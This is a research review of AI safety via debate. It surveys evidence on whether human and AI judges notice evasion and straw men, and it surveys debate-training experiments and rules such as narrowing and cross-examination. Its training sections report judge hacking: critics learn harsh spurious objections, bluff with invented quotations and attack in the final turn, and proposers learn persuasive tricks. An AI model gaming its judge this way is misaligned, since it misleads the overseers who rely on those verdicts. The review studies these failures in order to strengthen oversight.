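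People also find it difficult to judge such accusations. In an experiment with 209 voters in *The power of political journalists as deception detectors*, a journalist accused a politician of deception, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The voters' view of the politician depended on what motive they thought the journalist had for deceiving them. A debate judge can't rely on motive, because both debaters have the same motive to call the other evasive. In a second experiment, with 259 voters, the journalist falsely accused the politician of evasion, and for most voters it made no difference whether the politician refuted the accusation. A debater who did answer might therefore gain little by saying so, unless the judge goes back and checks.

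### Straw men

A straw man is harder to detect than a change of subject because it stays on the topic.

*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) summarises an early test by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009). Participants read statements from two invented candidates for public office, and one candidate's statement either did or didn't contain a straw man. Overall, the straw man had no effect on which candidate people preferred. It helped the candidate who used it when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but neither helped nor hurt when they believed it was in their own state. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly.

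This suggests that a judge who cares about the answer is harder to fool. But the participants with a personal stake didn't penalise the straw man either, so a debater with no better reply would have lost nothing by using one.

*What makes a straw man acceptable* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) found that people accept a distortion more readily when it attacks the speaker's argument than when it attacks their standpoint. This is a problem for oversight debates because the two standpoints are fixed in writing before the debate starts, so a debater who wants to distort something will usually distort an argument.

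They also found that a straw man is more acceptable when its two arguments stand side by side than when a causal connective links them. In related work that Younis describes, the connective was the French word *puisque* ("since"), which may alert readers that the speaker is attributing a view to someone. "Since you think bridges never weaken, you would let any lorry across" prompts the reader to check what the other person thinks. The same distortion is implied in "Bridges weaken. We can't let every lorry across", but it is harder to notice.

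#### Noticing without changing the verdict

Younis then tested whether misrepresenting an opponent benefits the speaker. In each of six short dialogues, speaker A gave two arguments for donating to one charity. Speaker B either summarised A's arguments accurately, misrepresented them, or didn't mention them, and then gave one argument for another charity. In a preliminary test, 81 people rated the accuracy of the summaries from 1 to 7. The accurate ones averaged 4.88 and the distorted ones 2.54, so people could tell them apart when asked to.

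The main experiments had 200 people each and didn't mention accuracy:

| What participants judged (7-point scales) | Misrepresentation compared with an accurate summary | Misrepresentation compared with no summary |
|---|---|---|
| B's trustworthiness | −0.39 (*d* = 0.34) | −0.35 (*d* = 0.30) |
| Reasonableness of B's reply | −0.74 (*d* = 0.55) | −0.67 (*d* = 0.49) |
| How persuasive B was | −0.15 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

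Here *d* is Cohen's *d*, the size of the difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People's stated choice of charity didn't change significantly either.

So people thought less of a speaker who misrepresented the opponent, but were no less persuaded. That matters in a debate, where the judge's verdict is what counts, but there is reason to think the participants reasoned well. Younis points out that B's own argument was always the same, and that it is sensible to separate a speaker's conduct from the strength of the case. B also never refuted A in any version, so A's arguments were equally unanswered each time, and an ideal judge would have been equally persuaded.

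The result is slightly reassuring. If readers had mistaken the distortion for a refutation, B should have been more persuasive with it than with no summary, but the difference was only 0.03 points. A distortion might still work better when the speaker then argues against it, as a debater would.

#### Readers with the text in front of them

Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, studied a situation closer to a judge's. Their 20 participants, who were left-leaning and interested in politics, read 30 political exchanges. In 20 of these, the second speaker exaggerated or otherwise changed what the first had said. For example, one speaker calls for doing more to help refugees fleeing war, and the other objects to letting "anyone and everyone" into the country without background checks.

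The participants first read each exchange quickly and answered a question about it from memory. They made more mistakes when the question used the distorted wording than when it used the original. A straw man might therefore replace the original argument in memory, but a general tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern.

Next the judges reread each exchange at their own pace, with both arguments on the screen, and rated each argument's quality from 1 to 10. They rated replies with a straw man 0.85 points lower than other replies (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 1.43). But they rated left-wing replies 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones, a difference about four times as large, although they had been told to ignore their own opinions. Straw men may not account for all of the 0.85-point difference, because there were only ten other replies and they were about different subjects.

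Finally, an interviewer went through the exchanges again and asked the participants to explain each rating. They mentioned the distortion less than half the time, and no more often when they disagreed with the speaker responsible for it. Most of them probably hadn't identified it, since they had a strong reason to mention a distortion in a right-wing reply they had already rated badly. Some may have noticed it without saying so.

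The sample is small and comes from one side of politics, but the result gives reason to doubt that a transcript will solve the problem. The participants were seeing each exchange for the third time, with both versions of the argument on the screen. A judge who vaguely senses that something is wrong may lower a rating by a point, but won't know from that feeling which argument is still unanswered.

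### People judging AI debates

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, 507 online participants each took part in one of five conditions. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three rounds and at most 100 words per speech. Others heard from a single adviser. Participants chose between two statements before and after the debate or advice. In one pair, the true statement was that the US government banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it gave up research into them as unviable.

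The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% came from the 92 people who judged a debate alone. Among the 80 who heard from one adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages show how many people changed their answers:

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and switched | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Started right and switched | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

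People who heard from one adviser were about equally likely to switch whether they had started right or wrong, as if the adviser had persuaded them regardless of the truth. With a debate, people who started wrong were three times as likely to switch as those who started right. So although 57.6% is not far above chance, the judges were getting useful information from the debates.

The gain is probably smaller than 16 points, though. Another 232 people, in two groups, read debates in the same format before discussing them with other judges. Before any discussion, accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and by 4 in the other. Across all three groups, the number of right answers rose from 157 to 190 out of 324, or from about 48% to 59%.

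Judges who felt sure after a debate were more often right, and those who reported at least 85% confidence chose the right statement 75% of the time. But people who heard from a single adviser also became more confident, going from 57% to 73%, without becoming more accurate. Discussing the debate with other people had the same effect. Combining three judges' votes, weighted by confidence, however, brought accuracy to 65%.

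#### Why better verdicts don't show that judges follow the replies

A judge can reach the right answer without noticing whether the debaters answered each other. In the debate about supersonic flights, one debater opens by saying that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other says that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who remembers Concorde can settle the question before either debater has replied to the other.

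The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's argument. When the first debater says that the opposing statement contradicts Concorde's success, this can only be an attack on the statement assigned to the opponent. A judge who takes it for a rebuttal of the opponent's argument is mistaken, yet still picks the right answer.

Carro and colleagues also tested 89 people who read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same general topic. For example, someone might read about the flight ban and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the debated question, though the true difference could be as large as 13 to 15 points either way. If the benefit does carry over to other questions,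 it probably comes mainly from learning a general fact, such as that supersonic airliners existed, because detailed replies about the flight ban wouldn't help much with a question about an accident.

To find out whether judges follow the replies, researchers could ask them directly. After each reply, a judge would say whether it answered the argument before it, and some of the replies would be planted dodges. This would measure *h* and *m*, the chances that a judge credits a reply that hits the flaw and one that misses. Suppose a judge credits 90% of the hits and 60% of the misses, and the opponent finds a real flaw 80% of the time. A credited refutation then multiplies the odds that the argument is flawed by only 1.4:

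$$1+\frac{0.8\,(0.9-0.6)}{0.6}=1.4.$$

This would rise to about 1.5 if the judge learned to recognise every hit, and to 2.6 if the judge credited half as many misses. So judges like this would benefit much more from practice at spotting dodges than at recognising good replies.

#### AI judges of the same debates

The AI judges in these experiments did not improve as much as the human judges in most settings, but they usually started with far more right answers. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance, but it was still more accurate than the human judges. GPT-4o and two Gemini models changed little. They probably knew most of the facts from their training and had less to learn. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, did clearly worse after the debates, which led it to abandon many right answers and lowered its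 accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic, so that some would start out wrong. Averaged over both beliefs, accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4's average barely changed, but its accuracy with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues had told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first half of that instruction, so keeping the belief is weak evidence that it couldn't follow the argument.

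Some AI judges also discussed the debates in panels. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, somewhat more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### From a casual listener to a careful judge

A judge in an oversight debate has several advantages over someone watching politicians on television. The experiments test most of them separately:

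| What the judge has | Closest evidence | What probably carries over |
|---|---|---|
| A written record | Displaying the question raised recall from 39% to 88% | Judges should rarely forget the question |
| Instructions to look for dodges | These raised recall from 39% to 69% | Instructions help, but not enough alone |
| Time to reread | Unhurried readers mentioned straw men less than half the time | Judges will still miss distorted arguments |
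| A stake in the answer | It removed the benefit of a straw man without creating a penalty | Judges are harder to fool, but dodging may still cost nothing |

The written record probably makes the biggest difference to whether judges notice an evasion, but mainly when the evasion is crude. A judge can decide whether a speech about health care answers a question about drugs just by comparing the topics. It is harder to decide whether a reply meets an argument, because the judge has to work out what the argument depends on, and a judge who knows less than the debaters may not be able to. Even Michael and colleagues' judges, who had a transcript and a reason to be accurate, sometimes missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

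Training could make more difference than any of these, but the straw man experiments can't show whether it does. Seremeta and colleagues excluded people with a background in argumentation theory, philosophy or cognitive science. For the test of reasonableness, Younis excluded people who had taken courses in argumentation. Both wanted to know how ordinary readers judge arguments.

Adjudicators from competitive debating would be good to test next because they practise charting which arguments each side has answered, which is close to the skill an oversight judge needs. Researchers could give adjudicators and untrained readers the same transcripts, with dodges and straw men planted in some of the replies, and ask both groups to mark every argument that went unanswered. Some replies should also rightly ignore a point that doesn't matter. Adjudicators are used to penalising dropped arguments,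 so they might catch more of the real evasions but also mark down these harmless omissions.

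## AI judges, and what training against them rewards

AI judges now recognise most dodged questions, but researchers have barely tested whether these judges notice when a reply misses an argument. This matters because training teaches debaters to do whatever wins the judge's vote. In one large experiment, debate training kept the judge reliable, but only when the critic had to be brief. In another, critics learned to win with harsh objections to correct solutions.

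Training needs an AI judge because people can't read enough debates. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran 512 debates per training step, so a hundred steps required more than 50,000 verdicts.

### Recognising a dodged question

The largest tests of evasion use political interviews. Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *I Never Said That*, collected 3,445 questions and answers from interviews with four US presidents. Annotators sorted the answers into three categories, which divide further into nine types. A *clear reply* has only one interpretation, a *clear non-reply* openly withholds the information, and an *ambivalent* reply looks like an answer but leaves room for interpretation. For example, an ambivalent reply to "Have you seen my chocolates?" might be that the children were in the room this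 morning, which hints at an answer, or that chocolates shouldn't be kept all around the house, which deflects the question.

Three annotators labelled the same 317 answers. Their kappa was 0.64 for the three categories and 0.48 for the nine types. They almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies, so most of their disagreements were about ambivalent replies.

In 2024, the best model, which had been trained on the dataset, had an average F1 of 0.68 on the three categories. A version of ChatGPT without that training reached about 0.51 at best. Models have improved a lot since then. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used 237 new answers. The winning system scored 0.89 on the three categories, although the best score on the nine types was 0.68. The winner chose one of the nine types first and worked out the category from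 that, so mistaking one type of ambivalent reply for another did not lower its score on the three categories.

As with the Touché graders, an F1 score doesn't show how many evasions are labelled clear. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes the third-placed system, gives precision and recall for each category, from which the counts can be worked out. The system's first stage labelled 75 of the 85 clear replies as clear (88%), along with 23 of the 152 other answers (15%). A "clear" label therefore multiplies the odds that a reply really is clear by about 5.8.

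A second stage revised some of the labels. On a separate set of 308 answers, it reduced the number of unclear answers labelled clear from 37 to 21. But it also reduced the number of clear answers correctly labelled from 66 to 54, out of 79. A debate judge faces the same trade-off between missing evasions and penalising debaters who did answer.

These scores probably overstate how well an AI judge would do in a debate, because it is easier to tell what information would answer a question than which premise matters most to an argument. Judges also need background knowledge. In an example from the 2024 dataset, an interviewer asks whether the Federal Reserve made the right move, and the president replies that Bernanke is doing a great job. A model that doesn't know that Bernanke was chairman of the Federal Reserve will take this for a dodge. A judge could make the same kind of mistake in oversight,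 where the judge knows less than the debaters by design.

Long exchanges also make the task harder. The 2024 models' F1 scores were up to 0.16 higher when an interviewer asked one question at a time than when the interviewer asked several together. Debate speeches often contain several arguments.

### Recognising a deflected argument

Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, comes closer to debate by looking at ways of deflecting a claim. The aim was to find out whether four recent models would write deflections on request, so the study doesn't directly test judges. But two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, labelled almost 24,000 responses without seeing the instructions behind them. How often they agreed gives some idea of which deflections are hard to recognise:

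| Deflection | Example reply to the claim that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup | Kappa | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | The speaker never followed football | 0.87 | 94.9% |
| Whataboutism | France's win in 2018 was controversial too | 0.84 | 93.6% |
| Red herring | What matters is whether Qatar should have hosted | 0.68 | 84.5% |

When told to deflect without being told how, the models mostly wrote red herrings, the kind of evasion the judges agreed about least. This is bad for oversight, because judges may have the most trouble identifying the evasion that models produce most easily.

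Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, and Kanke had no human labels to check them against. The task was also easier than spotting an evasion in a real debate. In about a third of the responses, the model named the fallacy it was using, which a debater trying to win would have no reason to do.

### Judging speeches and debates

A model that judges speeches well in general might also notice evasions. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. The best models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did worse.

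AI judges could agree well with people on rankings and still give different scores. Qwen-72B, one of the better judges, gave speeches by human experts about 4 out of 5, as people did. But it gave speeches written by the old model GPT-2 only about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

Five of the best judges also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those by human experts. The judges may have been rewarding tidiness, since GPT-4.1 wrote in neat paragraphs with a clear structure while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. Nobody collected human ratings of the GPT-4.1 speeches, so it isn't clear whether people would have agreed.

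All 631 speeches in the test were opening speeches, with no opponent to answer, so a model could match human raters perfectly and still be unable to recognise a rebuttal. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that judging how arguments and counterarguments build on each other is still an open problem.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models from early 2025 hold 60 full debates on policy questions. Six AI judges gave verdicts, using criteria that included tracking unanswered arguments and looking for direct clash between the debaters. Even so, the judges disagreed with each other, and a single judge could give different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, although the motions were meant to be balanced.

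The questions had no known right answer, and some of the debates may have been close, so the disagreement doesn't show that the judges missed unanswered arguments.

The debaters didn't seem to notice when an opponent had weakened their case. Their average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%.

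### When evasion pays

A judge who misses evasions can do more damage in training than in a single debate, because debaters learn from what it misses. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose that a debater faces a sound argument and has these chances of winning:

- 0.3 if it engages with the argument
- 0.5 if it evades the argument and the judge doesn't notice
- 0.1 if it evades the argument and the judge notices

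If the judge notices a share *q* of evasions, an evasive debater wins with probability

$$0.5(1-q)+0.1q=0.5-0.4q.$$

The evasive debater's chance of winning is more than 30% as long as *q* is below one half. If the judge notices 20% of evasions, the chance is 42%, so training will favour evasion. If the judge notices 80%, the chance falls to 18% and engaging is better.

The average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose the judge notices 90% of changes of subject but only 40% of straw men. If the two are equally common, it notices 65% of evasions overall, which seems high enough. But a debater who uses a straw man still wins 34% of the time, and so does better than one who engages. Training will tend to reinforce the kind of evasion the judge is worst at noticing.

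#### Why evasion should cluster on the wrong side

Evasion is much less attractive against a flawed argument, because the debater can win by exposing the flaw. If exposing it wins 80% of the time, engaging is better however bad the judge is at noticing evasion, since evasion wins at most 50% of the time.

Debaters with the wrong answer should face sound arguments more often, since sound arguments usually support the right answer. Say they do in 80% of debates, compared with 30% for debaters with the right answer, who sometimes face good evidence that points the wrong way. If both sides evade sound arguments and answer the rest, and the judge notices 40% of evasions, then the judge catches the wrong side evading in 32% of debates and the right side in 12%. Catching a debater multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.32/0.12, or about 2.7. A judge that had thought the two answers equally likely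 should now be 73% confident that the evasive debater is wrong.

This evidence is weaker if the judge also flags debaters who did engage. If it wrongly flags 10% of the replies that engage, it flags the debater defending the wrong answer in 34% of debates and the one defending the right answer in 19%, so the factor falls to about 1.8.

In two situations, the judge could learn nothing about who was right from noticing an evasion. First, suppose the judge noticed only 10% of evasions, and evading won 95% of the time when unnoticed and 10% when noticed. Evading would then win about 87% of the time overall (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 80% for exposing a flaw, so both sides would do better to evade every argument. Second, if the judge noticed most evasions of every kind, well-trained debaters would stop evading, and any remaining accusations would be mistakes. The judge would still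 have to keep checking, because debaters would have a reason to evade again if the checks stopped.

Researchers haven't yet tested the prediction that evasion is more common among debaters arguing for the wrong answer. A test would need labels for both sides' replies, before and after training, but Michael and colleagues labelled only the honest side's failures to respond.

### Training with short critiques

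*Judge hacking* means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied how debate affects it, using competition mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the known answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where they trained the model directly on them.

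They first trained Alice, the proposer, without a critic. The judge's votes kept shifting in her favor, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice had learned persuasive tricks unrelated to the mathematics, and by 60% of the way through training, the most common one appeared in almost all her solutions. The judge's written evaluations also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

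Adding Bob, a critic, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. It also raised Alice's best accuracy on new problems:

| What Alice trained on | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the first and last rows, or about 45%. The gain is small, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the true answers. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, because developers in real oversight have no answer key and can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop there.

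#### What the critic learned

Bob learned two main ways to criticise Alice's solutions. He pointed out steps she had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. He also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. These complaints were mostly surface replies and rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

Bob's instructions made little difference. One prompt told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against them. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did with either prompt, because he received more reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer.

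The good results also depended on limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, though he could think privately for as long as he liked. Without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. The researchers also report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. She can't learn much from her reward if she loses whether she is right or wrong.

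Some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a word limit may leave Bob unable to expose a subtle mistake clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow. But Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the likely default when debate training has no such limit.

The researchers are less worried about dishonesty in Bob, the critic, because only Alice's first solution matters after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable if Bob's arguments work better against wrong solutions than right ones. But they were disappointed to find "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge" in his critiques. An appeal that works equally well against every solution gives Alice no reason to avoid mistakes.

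#### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

Another experiment helps to distinguish a critic who can't find the flaw from a judge who doesn't recognise it. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the true answers. When they rewarded him for correctly saying whether her solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

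So Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble persuading the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may have varied too much for Bob to learn from. A better critic wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

### An extra rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer work through most problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters. The team compared three formats: Alice's solution alone, her solution followed by Bob's critique, and both followed by her rebuttal.

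With the weakened judge, each extra turn made the verdicts more reliable during training and improved Alice's accuracy. When the debate with that judge included the rebuttal, she did almost as well as she had with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge.

The transcripts suggest why a rebuttal helped. When Bob had the last word, he often bluffed by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and he easily persuaded the weak judge. A rebuttal gave Alice a chance to expose these straw men. In the incentive model, this raises *q* and reduces the reward for evasion. The judge also focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

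But Alice's rebuttals weren't carefully reasoned. She used emphatic formatting and accusations against Bob, and he kept bluffing. Her rebuttal also meant that Bob no longer spoke last, which might have helped even if she had said nothing useful. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing her rebuttal with a restatement of the solution and checking whether the benefit remains.

### Critics that learned spurious objections

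Wells and colleagues got a less reassuring result from a similar game. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic responded, and a judge decided whether the solution was valid. In a longer version, the proposer could rebut the critique, and the critic then spoke again. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either another copy or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

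The proposer became more accurate in every version. With the weak judge, the proposer's final accuracy was between what it reached when trained without a critic and when trained on the true answers, as the researchers had hoped. But in the longer debates, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, often calling it incomplete. In the longer debates, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge. The published results come from one run of each version, though the researchers saw similar patterns in other experiments.

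It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 70% of solutions are right:

| | Accepts right solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 50% | 78% |
| Later in training | 30% | 10% | 48% |

The later judge is wrong more often than not, but it is still three times as likely to accept a right solution as a wrong one. The training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the proposer learns to prefer the right ones. A judge like this can be useful for training even if nobody could rely on it to check a particular solution. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected every solution, the training signal would disappear too.

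#### Why the two experiments differed

Wells and colleagues mainly blame two features of their game. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, and it always has the last word. But both were also true of Kenton and colleagues' debates without a rebuttal, where the judge stayed reliable. Other differences must therefore have mattered:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
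|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement | Easier, and largely within the model's ability at the start |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, initially about as good at the problems as the debaters | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debater |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words |
| Private reasoning | No limit | At most 768 tokens |
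| Last word | The critic, or the proposer if there was a rebuttal | The critic |

The word limit is the most likely explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic came to dominate the game when there was no limit. The difficulty of the problems may also have contributed. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic has few mistakes to find and practices almost entirely against sound arguments, which rewards evasion. Harder problems give the critic more real mistakes to attack, and so more chances to learn that finding them wins.

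Kenton and colleagues also think the other team restricted the debaters' reasoning because its problems were easier. A critic with little room to check the mathematics has another reason to make general complaints instead. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

Wells and colleagues also tried debates in which each side proposed its own solution instead of defending an assigned answer. The two solutions were often essentially the same, and the debaters then either agreed or, if the rules didn't allow that, argued about superficial details rather than the main question.

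#### Whether the critic needs training

Leaving the critic untrained would prevent it from learning to raise spurious objections, but the evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment gained almost nothing from optimising the critic as well as the proposer, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, debates with an untrained critic did no better than having no critic.

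The methods may explain this. Arcadia Alignment only selected from samples, whereas Kenton and colleagues repeatedly updated the model. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn to get round an opponent that never changes. Selecting from samples can't reveal tricks that the original model would almost never produce.

### Whether a better judge would be enough

It seems obvious that a stronger judge would be harder to hack. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this with small models solving school arithmetic problems, without a critic. One of them had half a billion parameters and began by solving 33% of the test problems. After 150 training steps with judges of three sizes, the results were:

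| Judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% |

By the end of training, the smallest judge accepted nearly every answer, and the model had lost most of its abilities. Training on the true answers left accuracy at 32%, so the judge's verdicts probably caused the loss, rather than training in general. Even the largest judge came to accept more answers, though the model did not improve.

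Across 12 combinations of model and judge, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to end up less badly fooled (rank correlation −0.69, with a wide confidence interval of −0.94 to −0.14). Kenton and colleagues had emphasised the difference in ability between the model and its judge. Wang found some evidence against this, because in two planned comparisons the judge with the bigger advantage over its model was fooled sooner. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas oversight debate is meant for judges weaker than the models they oversee.

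Stronger judges can also fail in ways that are harder to see. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares training with ordinary judges and with judges that reason before giving a score. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from a separate, stronger judge by learning to write misleading answers, which also fooled other AI judges on a widely used benchmark.

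Kenton and colleagues found that their model's success at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its success in training on true answers did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a debater that learns an effective evasion on one subject may be able to use it on many others.

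## Rules that make debaters answer

Rules can put debaters who dodge at a disadvantage, so that the judge doesn't have to notice every dodge. Little measured evidence supports the rules designed to restrain opponents who want to win, and the measured gains come from methods in which the models work together.

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran between people in late 2019. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one.

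Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, and judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked its own question to gain control of the debate.

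The team's solution was to make each round narrower than the one before:

1. Each debater makes an argument consisting of two to four short claims.
2. Each raises objections to the other's argument.
3. Each concedes or contests the objections it has received.
4. One contested objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When nobody contests anything, or after a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the entire debate on the final round.

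Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To defend this, it claims there are five primes up to 10, and then that two of those lie between 5 and 10. The judge now has to check only a few numbers, and the dishonest debater can't change the subject because the last round covers only those numbers.

Narrowing creates problems, though. A debater can make several true claims that together suggest something false, leaving no single claim worth attacking. In *Debate update*, a follow-up from later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano add the option of debating whether the claims support the answer. Someone also has to choose which objection comes next, and a dishonest debater could keep steering back to the same question forever. To discourage this, Barnes and Christiano deduct a small part of a debater's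 score for choosing.

The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They chose this target partly because it is quick to check and partly because they wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage rather than one visible only in statistics.

### Cross-examination

Narrowing gave debaters a new way to evade, because a short claim taken out of context is often ambiguous. In the example about primes, "between 5 and 10" might or might not include 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, since it is also among the primes up to 5. If it doesn't, the range contains only 7. The dishonest debater needs both meanings for the argument to work, and can pick whichever one protects the step under attack.

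The same thing happened in the physics debates. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't show that the total displacement does. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The honest debater could try to explain this, but doing so took up much of a 250-character turn and often failed to convince the judge.

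*Cross-examination* makes the debater choose a meaning before it knows which step the opponent will attack. The system saves a copy of each debater just after it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the claim that the range contains two primes. If the copy says that the range includes 5, the honest debater attacks the addition instead. If copies give conflicting answers, the honest debater can show the judge the conflict.

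This differs from letting the judge ask questions, which didn't raise accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Here the opponent asks the questions, and the opponent is more likely to know where the argument is weak. The questions also take little of the judge's time, since the judge sees only the exchanges a debater chooses to quote.

In theory, cross-examination extends what perfect debaters can establish from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Like the original PSPACE result, this assumes debaters have unlimited computing power.

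The main difficulty with human debaters is that nobody can save a copy of them. Barnes and colleagues suggest two substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. This works only if both sides act in good faith. In the other, debaters work in pairs, and a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement says what it meant. Language models make this much easier, because a system can rerun the model on the earlier part of the transcript.

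But a model's answers also vary from one run to the next, which could hurt honest debaters. Under the 2019 rules, a debater could ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it liked. If an honest model gives a muddled answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one muddled answer in ten is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The judge should therefore see all the answers, or at least how many times the debater asked.

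A copy can also refuse to commit, for example by saying the question is badly framed. The debater should then be unable to rely on the claim, because the opponent can quote the refusal when the claim reappears. Barnes and colleagues still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method. They report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", which is encouraging but isn't a measurement.

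### Counting silence as agreement

A simpler way to discourage evasion is to treat every unanswered argument as conceded. Prasad and Nguyen included this rule in their instructions to debaters. The instructions also required debaters to address every major opposing argument and gave less weight to answers that came only in the final speech. In the rebuttal round, debaters had to quote the exact claim they were answering. Because every debate used these instructions, the study can't show whether they made debaters more responsive.

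Barnes and colleagues' rules include a similar presumption. If a debater concedes an objection it could have contested, the judge assumes the objection would probably have succeeded. The judge also assumes that claims nobody objected to have no obvious flaws.

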